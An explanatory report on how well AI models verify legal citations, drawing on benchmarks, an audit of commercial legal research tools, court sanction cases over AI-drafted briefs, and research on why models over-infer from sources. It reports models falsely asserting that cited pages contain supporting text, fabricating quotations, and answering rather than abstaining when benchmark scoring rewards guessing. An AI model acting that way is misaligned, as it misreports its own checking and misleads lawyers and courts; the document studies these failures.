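Verma read the reasons GPT-5 gave for accepting citations to the wrong page. One citation supports the proposition that courts must analyze statements to investors in context. The correct page is 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's casino company, but the altered citation gives page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and said the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider a misrepresentation in context, although page 371 contains no such sentence.

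For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 gave a similar assurance that the text was there. Where the paragraph quoted the case word for word, the quotation was missing from the cited page 92% of the time. He attributes this to models treating topical overlap as support. Another page of the same opinion usually concerns the same dispute and often the same doctrine, so it looks relevant.

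One of the easy swaps supports this account. A paragraph quoted *Wesberry v. Sanders* on courts' power to review congressional districts, but its citation had been changed to *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a case about minority voting districts. A model accepted the new citation, although *Bartlett* addresses a different question and does not contain the quotation.

But some of the reasons the models gave also suggest that they relied on memory. The paragraph citing *SEC v. Chenery* said that agencies need not justify their discretion "in any particular manner". GPT-5 claimed to find this on the wrong page and continued the quotation with "or with artistic refinement". Those words come from the Supreme Court's opinion, so GPT-5 may have been recalling the case instead of reading the page. Memory would also help explain why models caught most swaps to a different case cited nearby, which often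 shares the topic, but missed so many wrong pages. A model that recalls that *Chenery* supports the proposition may be less likely to check the page. Repeating the experiment with opinions issued after the models' training would help separate the two explanations.

Some of the planted errors may not be errors, because a neighboring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts reviewed a sample of 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the intended labels 84–88% of the time on average. Disputed labels could therefore explain some of the 39–63% miss rate on court opinions, but probably not all of it.

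A smaller experiment replaced the cited case with one that it distinguishes or criticizes. With the ordinary prompt, models flagged 68–100% of these errors. This suggests that they are easier to detect than wrong pages, although Verma says they may be harder. The samples had at most 37 citations each, and some models also rejected many valid citations in this test.

### Five kinds of planted error

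The model receives the source in both of those tests, but in LePhantomCite, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, it must also find the source. The benchmark has 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had AI tools that could invent citations. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for an earlier study, and most of these statements are wrong.

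The model must list every faulty passage in a text. It can take up to 30 steps to look up citations in CourtListener, read opinions and search the web. The table shows *recall*, the share of planted errors that the system found, for GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Error type | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Gave a random volume and page in an invented reporter | 100% | 93.5% |
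| Case name mismatch | Combined the name of one real case with the citation of another | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same opinion | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | Had a model alter the holding, or used a wrong holding from the earlier study | 83.2% | 66.4% |
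| All | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Only two of these error types, the wrong page and the misrepresented content, concern whether the authority supports the claim. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 found 265 of the 314 errors in the test set, including 137 of the 184 errors of these two types (about 74%).

Many of GPT-5's 49 misses had little to do with legal reading. The error analysis implies that 18 occurred because the model ran out of steps, often after repeating a failed search. Another 15 were reliability failures, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format.

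### Why most of GPT-5's warnings were false

*Precision*, the share of warnings that are correct, was 40.8% for GPT-5 and 76.1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's precision was higher perhaps partly because it gave so few warnings about page numbers.

Liu and colleagues point out gaps in the free databases. A CourtListener lookup does not find 132 of the genuine citations in the test set. GPT-5 flagged 33 of these as errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87, and Opus 4.8 flagged 14. These gaps are a problem for anyone without a subscription to a commercial database, but they explain little of GPT-5's low precision. GPT-5 found 265 errors at 40.8% precision, which implies roughly 385 false warnings, far more than 33.

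Some of the other warnings counted as false may have been correct. The benchmark treats the original briefs as correct, but GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers, including a citation to volume 216 of a reporter instead of 276. The researchers corrected the answer key after reviewing GPT-5's warnings about non-existent cases, mismatched names and misquotations. They do not report the same review for warnings about pages and holdings. If GPT-5 flagged a holding that a lawyer overstated in 2015, the benchmark may still count that warning as false.

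The results for wrong pages have also changed considerably. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's summary of the first version, reports that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of them. The summary attributes this to missing page numbers in free databases, not to the model's ability. An earlier version of the paper, *Legal Hallucination*, reports similar overall recall to the current one (82.8%) and somewhat higher precision (47.6%).

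Missing page numbers only partly explain why GPT-5 fails to catch wrong page citations. The current paper reports that 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or page numbers, but GPT-5 missed 47% of the wrong pages. In Verma's experiment, where every model had the text of the cited page, GPT-5 still missed 44% of wrong pages in court opinions.

### One model on all three tests

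Gemini 2.5 Flash took all three tests, which makes it possible to compare the designs without comparing different models.

| Test | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PARCEL | 90% | Under 1% of supported claims |
| Unrelated case, court opinions | 99% | 12% of valid citations |
| Wrong page, court opinions | 59% | 12% of valid citations |
| LePhantomCite, with search tools | 67% | 83% of warnings |

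Part of the spread in results comes from the kinds of error being tested. Two-thirds of PARCEL's bad claims contradict the decision, and a model that has the full text can find the conflict. When a citation gives the wrong page, that page doesn't support the claim but still shares its subject and vocabulary, and the claim is often a true statement of law. LePhantomCite also requires the model to search for the opinion and decide which parts of the text to check.

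The last column also mixes false alarm rates with precision. A false alarm rate is the share of good citations that are wrongly flagged, whereas precision is the share of flagged citations that are actually bad, which falls when fewer of the citations tested are bad. Three-quarters of PARCEL's claims are bad, compared with about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite. The proportion should be much lower in an ordinary brief, so the same model would have lower precision there.

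None of the tests isolates an overstated holding, the closest counterpart to an unstated assumption. Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example in which someone who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer cites the rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The citation is real and relevant, but it supports a narrower claim than the one the user needs.

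Models did very well on PARCEL's similar scope contradictions, but changing "if" to "regardless of" makes the conflict explicit. A writer who overstates a holding may just leave the condition out. LePhantomCite includes at least one error of that kind, in which a statement that "these rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge is changed to cover any private policies. Another altered holding in the same category is far easier to notice because it replaces a District of Columbia statute with the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Since the category includes both obvious and subtle errors, a single recall figure can't show how well models detect the subtle ones.

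Citing the wrong page is also a different kind of mistake from overstating a holding. If page 364 supports the proposition and the brief cites page 371, the judge loses a few minutes but does not get the law wrong. The low scores are worrying because the models' outputs described missing text as present, and the same kind of error could lead to approval of a claim that no page supports.

*LegalCiteTrust* scores the citations that seven systems produced in their own Chinese research reports, rather than using planted errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems averaged 0.89 to 0.92 for whether the source supported the claim and 0.92 to 0.96 for whether the report described the source accurately. When one Qwen model had a case search tool as well as a statute search tool, its reports contained more legal evidence, but its overall score for trustworthy citations fell from 0.80 to 0.74. The benchmark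 tests for mistakes that systems actually make, but it has no answer key of known errors, so the scores depend on its own judgment of each citation.

### Newer models

The newest models in the three tests are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, so the results do not cover the strongest systems of late 2026. The closest later evidence is *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), by one of PARCEL's creators. It uses the 5,314 test questions of CaseHOLD, each of which gives a passage from a court opinion and five possible holdings. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer.

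The six generative models, which included GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, still chose a holding in 38–86% of those questions. Gemini did best and the old GPT-4o-mini worst. All six are cheap models run with little or no reasoning, so their makers' leading systems might do better. The task also differs from checking a source, because the model never sees the cited case and has to judge from the passage which holding fits.

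Demir also tested four *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a holding in 30% of the questions where no listed holding was correct. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with under 8% for every generative model. Jev chose 128 fewer wrong holdings than Gemini but made at least 660 more unnecessary refusals, which means about five extra lookups for a lawyer per error avoided. Accepting the best generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and sending disagreements to a person for review, cut its wrong citations by half.

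## Errors in commercial research tools and court filings

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw) have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both added products that answer questions with a language model. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that searching a database first reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested three of these products in spring 2024 and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

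### How the audit scored the products

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before testing, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A practice question from the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
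| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that government negligence can violate due process |

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand for correctness and, if it was correct, for groundedness. An answer that passed both checks was *accurate*, and a false or misgrounded one was *hallucinated*. Refusals and correct answers without citations were *incomplete*. Another grader labeled 48 of the answers without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed 85% of the time.

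| Product | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March 22 – April 22 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | March 22 – April 22 | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May 23–27 | 42% | 25% | 33% |

GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than Lexis, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI's low rate is misleading, because the product searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and often gave incomplete answers. With incomplete answers excluded, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis.

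Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, and a single error was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. If errors were spread evenly through the text, a Westlaw answer cut to the length of a Lexis answer would contain an error about 22% of the time. Length could therefore explain most of the gap between the two products, but a longer answer still gives the lawyer more statements to check.

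These percentages do not measure current error rates. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before the paper came out, and Westlaw's product appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail on the questions lawyers normally ask. The hallucination rate counts both false answers and true answers that cite the wrong source, so it does not measure how often the tools misrepresent sources. The audit does show that linking every citation to a real document did not make the answers reliable.

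### Real documents, wrong conclusions

Westlaw's product wrongly answered that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized users' full rights in the digital goods they made in the online game Second Life. In the passage the product relied on, the court was describing an announcement of those rights by the defendant, the company behind the game. The answer follows from the passage only if the court adopted the announcement as its own view, which it did not.

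Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a Missouri law makes sleeping on state-owned land without permission a misdemeanor. In that opinion, the court describes the law and then strikes it down. The description alone does not show whether the law is still in force, so that passage would be labeled neutral, but the full opinion contradicts the claim. People outside the company cannot see which passages the system gave the model, so they cannot tell whether the model missed the ruling or never received it.

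A third example is an overstatement caused by an omitted condition, an error that tests of citation checking seldom isolate. Under a federal rule of evidence, a dying person's statement about the cause of death can be admissible in a homicide prosecution or a civil case. An answer from Ask Practical Law AI was that lawyers commonly use the rule in homicide prosecutions but that it could in theory apply to any case. The rule does not apply to other criminal prosecutions, such as a robbery trial.

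Magesh and colleagues compared each product's answers with the documents it had retrieved and judged what contributed to each hallucination. They could assign more than one cause to a hallucination.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that did not apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
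| Reasoned wrongly from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would help Lexis more than Westlaw, because Westlaw often found relevant material but misread it. These judgments are less certain than the hallucination rates because the systems are closed, but they suggest that retrieval and interpretation need separate tests.

Westlaw's product also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system removed citations to cases that Westlaw marks as no longer good law, but left the sentences that relied on those cases. If so, the citations would look cleaner, but readers would lose their best chance of noticing the error.

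### United States v. Farris

An error in a brief appears in a court record only if someone notices it. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the first clue was the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, had filed the brief for a man who had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case. The man was appealing an increase in his offense level under the federal sentencing guidelines, which the trial judge had imposed for his leadership role. CoCounsel is an AI product that Thomson Reuters offers with Westlaw. Its original developer, Casetext, had said in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts".

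The judges read the brief and found three faulty citations, all to real authorities:

| What the brief said | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| The commentary to the guidelines says that "mere presence or knowledge" of an offense does not make someone a participant. | No such sentence |
| *United States v. Washington* reversed an increase on similar facts, because "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough. | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation does not appear. |
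| *United States v. Anthony* vacated an increase because there was "no evidence" that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone else. | The court did vacate an increase, but over a counting method irrelevant to this appeal. The defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor, and the quotation does not appear. |

The court searched other relevant authorities for the quoted words and found nothing similar, so the quotations did not seem to have been attached to the wrong case by accident. The claim about *Anthony* would be the hardest to catch in a quick check, because a reader who looked up the outcome would find that the *Anthony* court had vacated an increase and might not notice that the brief gave a different reason. Farris's argument depended on the reason, since he wanted to show that people in his position should not get the increase.

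On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to explain. He said that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft that he then worked on for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way, and it repeated two of the false quotations. He admitted that AI had generated the errors and that he had not checked the draft properly. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and this was the first appeal on which he had used it this way. He had never been disciplined in a 40-year career.

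The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer, because the unchecked output had put false quotations and misleading arguments before the court. It added that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when a trusted legal publisher sells it, and cited the audit by Magesh and colleagues. That audit did not test CoCounsel, so its figures can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors. A single brief that a lawyer had edited for six hours can't show this either.

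Howe lost his fee for the appeal, and the court sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. It also removed him from the case, barred the use of his briefs and ordered new ones from another lawyer, which delayed the decision on his client's sentence.

### Valid law with invented support

A brief can offer false support for a correct statement of law. This happened in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina about which medicines a military health program covers. The plaintiff wanted to add documents to the *administrative record*, the file an agency had when it made its decision. Rudy Renfer, then a lawyer for the federal government, opposed the request in a brief that misused three real appeals court decisions.

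One of his quotations was close to the original. The brief quoted *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal* as holding that review "is limited to the administrative record" before the agency. The opinion says that review is "typically" limited to that record, and explains why courts often look beyond it in environmental cases. Dropping "typically" turned a general practice with an exception into a fixed rule. The brief also quoted two phrases that do not appear in the opinion, "mere allegations" and "must have considered", and credited the court with rejecting an argument that the opinion does not discuss.

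Even so, the court found that "the legal contentions in his filings were valid". Renfer's brief stated the law correctly but lacked support for it, like the statement on same-sex marriage that cites a case about police questioning. Federal Rule 11 requires lawyers to certify that their legal contentions have a basis in existing law, or in a reasonable argument for changing it, and Renfer's did. The court therefore sanctioned him under its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, which does not depend on whether the argument was right.

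Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. Under questioning at a hearing in March 2026, he instead said that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The court decided that serious sanctions would normally be justified, but gave him only a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally. According to news reports that the court cites, the Justice Department fired him the day after the hearing.

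### Removing only the quotation marks

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026) describes a Delaware law firm that responded to false quotations by deleting the quotation marks and keeping the sentences, rather than rereading the cases and correcting the claims. The case concerned the advance payment of legal costs. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day the plaintiffs' counsel filed a corrected version and admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations.

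The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that "fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a company director, who must act in another's interest. *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. When the defendants objected again, counsel insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations.

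The edit replaced a false quotation with a misrepresented source, which is harder to find because a word search no longer exposes it.

In July, Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to show why they should not be sanctioned. Among other things, Will asked why the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and whether he had read the opinions himself before filing the correction. Delaware's version of Rule 11 also covers legal contentions, and Will treated the invented propositions as grounds for inferring a violation. The lawyer and the firm apologized and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

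The final ruling came on November 13, 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that the firm was not penalized. Howe had said CoCounsel was unfamiliar to him, but unfamiliarity can't explain this case.

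### What the courts listed

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, observes that AI errors in court filings now often involve false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize than invented cases. The court listed 16 suspect quotations and five other misstatements of law or fact in the *Fletcher* brief, and did not describe any of the cited cases as non-existent. One misstatement was that an earlier decision had reversed a sanction when it had affirmed one. The lawyer had to pay $2,500.

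The largest of these lists is the appendix to *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (Bush, 2026), which sanctioned two lawyers over briefs in three appeals about a city fireworks show. The opinion is known for its strong language about fake cases, but only two of the appendix's 27 entries involve an authority the court could not find. One is *Berg v. Knox County*, cited for a rule on when judges must step aside. The court found it only in the lawyers' own brief, and it appears to be invented. The other is a section of the Tennessee Code. A third entry concerns a real case given a false citation, and the other 24 concern real sources, including the lawyers' own court record.

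Several of these entries illustrate different ways to misuse a real source:

- The brief cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the rule that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. The main opinion rejects the idea that false speech is generally unprotected.
- It claimed that *Kent State University v. Lexington Insurance* upheld a refusal to award legal fees. The court there had upheld an award.
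- It quoted the city as saying that the plaintiff had not filed "any response" to a motion. The city had said that he did not file one in time.
- It attributed a long quotation about judges as witnesses to *In re Continental Vending Machine*. That decision supports the proposition, but the quotation is not in it.

The last example is the reverse of a misrepresented source, since a reader who checked only the legal point would approve the citation. Anyone who opens the opinions should easily catch the claims about *Alvarez* and *Kent State*. A model that has the opinions probably would too, since models caught over 90% of reversed outcomes in the tests on New York decisions.

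It is unclear whether AI produced the errors in *Whiting*. The court issued an order asking the two lawyers whether they had used generative AI, and they responded by challenging the order's validity. LawNext notes that the court never expressly found that AI was responsible. The court held that lawyers must read every authority they cite, whatever tool they use. It ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and the two together to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs.

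| Case | What the court found | Authorities it could not find | Was AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* | Three false quotations and two misstated holdings | None | Yes, the lawyer admitted it |
| *Fivehouse* | Eight faulty uses of three real decisions | None | Yes, the lawyer admitted it |
| *Fletcher* | 16 suspect quotations and five other misstatements | None listed | Yes, the court found that AI drafted much or all of the brief |
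| *Leiske* | Fabricated quotations and invented propositions | Mentioned, but not counted | Yes, the lawyer admitted it |
| *Whiting* | 27 entries, some of them repeats | Two | Not determined |

These five cases show that misrepresented sources reach courts, but they are not a representative sample, and they were chosen partly because they involve real authorities. The errors are also difficult to count. In *Whiting*, one false quotation from a decision about legal fees appears six times across four briefs, so it could count as one error, four or six.

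### Why court records cannot give an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court orders about AI-generated errors. Elrod reports that by February 18, 2026, it listed 239 cases involving lawyers in the United States, not counting errors by judges or by people representing themselves. These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have written with AI. Lawyers seldom have to disclose their use of AI, and courts have no reason to ask about it when a brief's citations are correct.

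The count of 239 is also incomplete, because an error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and the order connects it to AI. Opposing lawyers do not reliably report errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reviewed a motion by IBSpot.com and found eight places where the cited authorities did not support the argument, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. The other side had pointed out only one of the eight, a false quotation.

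Judges also leave out minor and ambiguous problems. Bush calls the *Whiting* list conservative because it excludes typing errors, sloppy citations and anything only arguably a misrepresentation. That is a fair way to decide whom to punish, but it removes the ambiguous cases that would be most useful for studying unsupported inferences.

The chance of detection also depends on the type of error. Suppose that 1,000 briefs contain an invented case and another 1,000 misrepresent a real one. If courts notice half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, the records will contain 500 invented cases and 50 misrepresentations, making invented cases look ten times as common. These numbers are hypothetical, but real records are probably biased in the same direction, because a database lookup can expose an invented case in seconds, while detecting a misrepresentation takes careful reading. Elrod's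 observation that false claims about real cases are now common therefore likely understates the problem.

Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. The number of recorded cases could rise because models make more mistakes, because more lawyers use them, or because judges have learned what to look for. The cause of an error is often uncertain too. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted to using AI only when the court asked directly. Lawyers also misquoted cases before they had language models. GPT-5 found such mistakes in briefs from 2012 to 2021. To estimate how many errors AI has added, someone would need to read every source cited in a random sample of filings from before and after its arrival.

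Sanctions records are least informative about unstated assumptions. Courts punish lawyers for inventing a quotation or stating the opposite of a case's holding. If a lawyer quotes a real case accurately but infers more than it supports, the opponent objects and the judge rejects the argument. Convolve's claim that its spoken disclosures were confidential failed this way. An AI-drafted brief with the same weakness would lose and would not appear in any database of AI errors.

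## Why models go beyond the text

Court records show the errors in a brief, but not why a model made them. Suppose a model reads the confidentiality clause and answers that the customer may not repeat the spoken prices. It might be imitating lawyers, who often leave a premise unstated. It might have learned that such agreements usually cover speech. Its training might have rewarded a definite answer over "the clause does not say". Or the user might have asked, in effect, for a lawyer's ordinary reading. Several of these could be true at once, and some explanations have much better evidence than others.

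### Legal writing that omits premises

A language model learns to continue text, so if judges often move from a fact to a conclusion without stating the rule that connects them, a model trained on their opinions may learn to do the same. Wang and Gilpin expect a model trained to reason like a lawyer to routinely infer more than a source supports, "because that is what legal interpretation does".

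Brena and colleagues' annotated tax opinions give some idea of how often judges leave out a premise. The corpus has 42 federal opinions on corporate reorganizations, dated 1935 to 1987. Two law students marked the passages that state a rule, apply it or reach a conclusion, and linked them to show which supports which. They could insert a missing rule or step only when it was strictly necessary and they could not find it elsewhere in the opinion.

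The final corpus has 82 insertions (37 rules and 45 steps of analysis), about two per opinion. The opinions state 603 pieces of argument explicitly, so about one in eight pieces of the completed arguments was missing from the text. In *Ringwalt v. United States* (1977), for example, the court finds that a taxpayer should count as the owner of a trust, and this finding satisfies a statutory requirement. The court's conclusion follows from that through a rule that the annotation marks as implicit.

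These counts depend heavily on the annotator. Both students annotated the same ten opinions, but one inserted 11 pieces and the other inserted 30. In one comparison of 64 places in the arguments, the first student made an insertion at 9 and the second at 16. They chose the same place only twice, which is about what chance alone would produce (9 × 16 / 64 = 2.25).

The corpus is also evidence about judges, not models. The link to models comes from an argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025). It concerns *abduction*, which means inferring a likely explanation, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it rained. Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue that models merely appear to reason this way, and that they appear to because they learned from human texts that contain such reasoning. They support this with examples, not an experiment.

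Imitation better explains why a model leaves an assumption unstated than why the assumption is unjustified. A judge who omits a rule is usually relying on one that exists and that other lawyers know, but a model that copies the style can rely on an unstated rule that does not exist. Researchers could test the effect of imitation directly by training one copy of a model on opinions as written and another on the same opinions with the missing premises restored, then comparing their rates of over-entailment. Nobody seems to have done this, and 82 insertions would be far too few for it.

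### Remembered facts

The role of memory has been easier to test. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three models whether one short sentence entailed another. They also asked each model whether the second sentence was true, taking a yes as a sign that the claim had appeared in its training data. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A model that still answers "entailed" is relying on something other than the first sentence.

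GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailed" for 41% of the hypotheses it considered true and 19% of the others. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they considered the hypothesis true. Those two models were trained only to predict text, so McKenna and colleagues trace the bias to that stage of training.

This comparison is partly correlational, because the statements a model considers true may differ from the rest in other ways. Changing the names in valid inferences gives stronger evidence. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is valid for any exporter and product. But replacing the names in such inferences with other well-known ones reduced the share that GPT-3.5 recognized as valid from 92% to 55%.

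The models also showed a bias that does not depend on remembering particular facts. With names replaced by placeholders, they were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when the premise used rarer words than the hypothesis. Relying on word frequency often works, because a specific word such as "sprint" tends to be rarer than a general word it entails, such as "run". In law, this bias might lead a model to accept a narrow clause as support for a broad claim, although the study tested no legal texts.

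Memory of particular facts probably explains little of the over-entailment on contracts. Confidentiality agreements use generic names such as "the Receiving Party", which resemble the placeholders in the experiment, and with placeholders GPT-3.5 labeled only two of the hypotheses true. Memory of what contracts usually say is a more likely explanation, since models could often predict a hidden clause from the contract's title and a question about it. Memory of particular facts matters more for published law, as when models accepted "leaving the scene" as a description of a section when they had been given only its number. Memory is not the only cause, though, because GPT-3 also applied the wrong provisions of statutes made of invented words, which it could not have memorized.

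### When memory and the text conflict

Other studies test whether models follow the supplied text or their memory when the two conflict, and the results vary. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of these studies. In a 2021 experiment that swapped names in a passage, models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment with fluently written false passages, they followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a "compliance regime", in which retrieved text overrides the answer the model would otherwise have given.

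These results do not settle the legal question. The confidentiality clause does not mention speech, so it does not contradict anything in the model's memory. A model could follow every text that contradicts its memory and still rely on memory for points a text does not cover.

A change in the law does create a direct conflict between what a model learned and the text it is given. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is less effective at correcting a model about facts that change over time or are disputed. Many legal rules fit both descriptions. A model that learned a rule from hundreds of older opinions may therefore keep applying it after reading the case that overruled it, but the experiments were not about law.

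A strong initial belief also seems to affect how a model reasons. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models wrote shorter reasoning, with fewer reasons against the alternatives, when they already strongly favored an answer. This is a correlation across questions, and easy questions may need less explanation. *DERELAB* (2026) comes closer to legal argument because it gives models new evidence that should sometimes defeat an earlier conclusion. It found a statistically significant bias toward the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

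What happens inside the model is still unclear. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Some heads seemed to favor memory and others the supplied text, but they could switch roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) altered the passage that determined the answer to test models trained with guidance from a stronger model. It relates their responses to what the model would have answered before that training and without the document, but does not claim to identify a mechanism.

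### Scoring that rewards an answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in an exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns a 60% probability to the clause covering spoken prices, its expected score is 0.6 points for answering that it does and zero for "I don't know". Guessing would have the higher expected score even if the probability were 5%.

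They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is:

- p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For the model that is 60% sure:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
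| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Letting the model search for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting that the search found nothing.

The argument about incentives applies to legal tests that accept only "yes" or "no", such as the bar exam questions, but it doesn't directly apply to the relabeled contracts, where "neutral" was an available answer and earned full credit when correct. For scoring to explain over-entailment there, models must have learned a habit of giving definite answers during training and kept it when the scoring changed, which the argument doesn't show. It also doesn't cover errors that depend on context missing from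 the prompt, such as whether a question about phones meant landlines, and many legal assumptions depend on missing context.

Some evidence for a habit comes from *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested these models on questions including school math problems with one necessary value removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if so. All of them abstained less reliably than the human participants. The models usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that models often answered a question even after showing signs of recognizing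 that it had no answer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained than versions trained only to follow instructions did. They attribute the difference to reasoning training. This is plausible, but the paired models can differ in other ways, including their training data. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning training, and also found that later training improved abstention in general but not on questions with missing context, the type most like an incomplete legal file.

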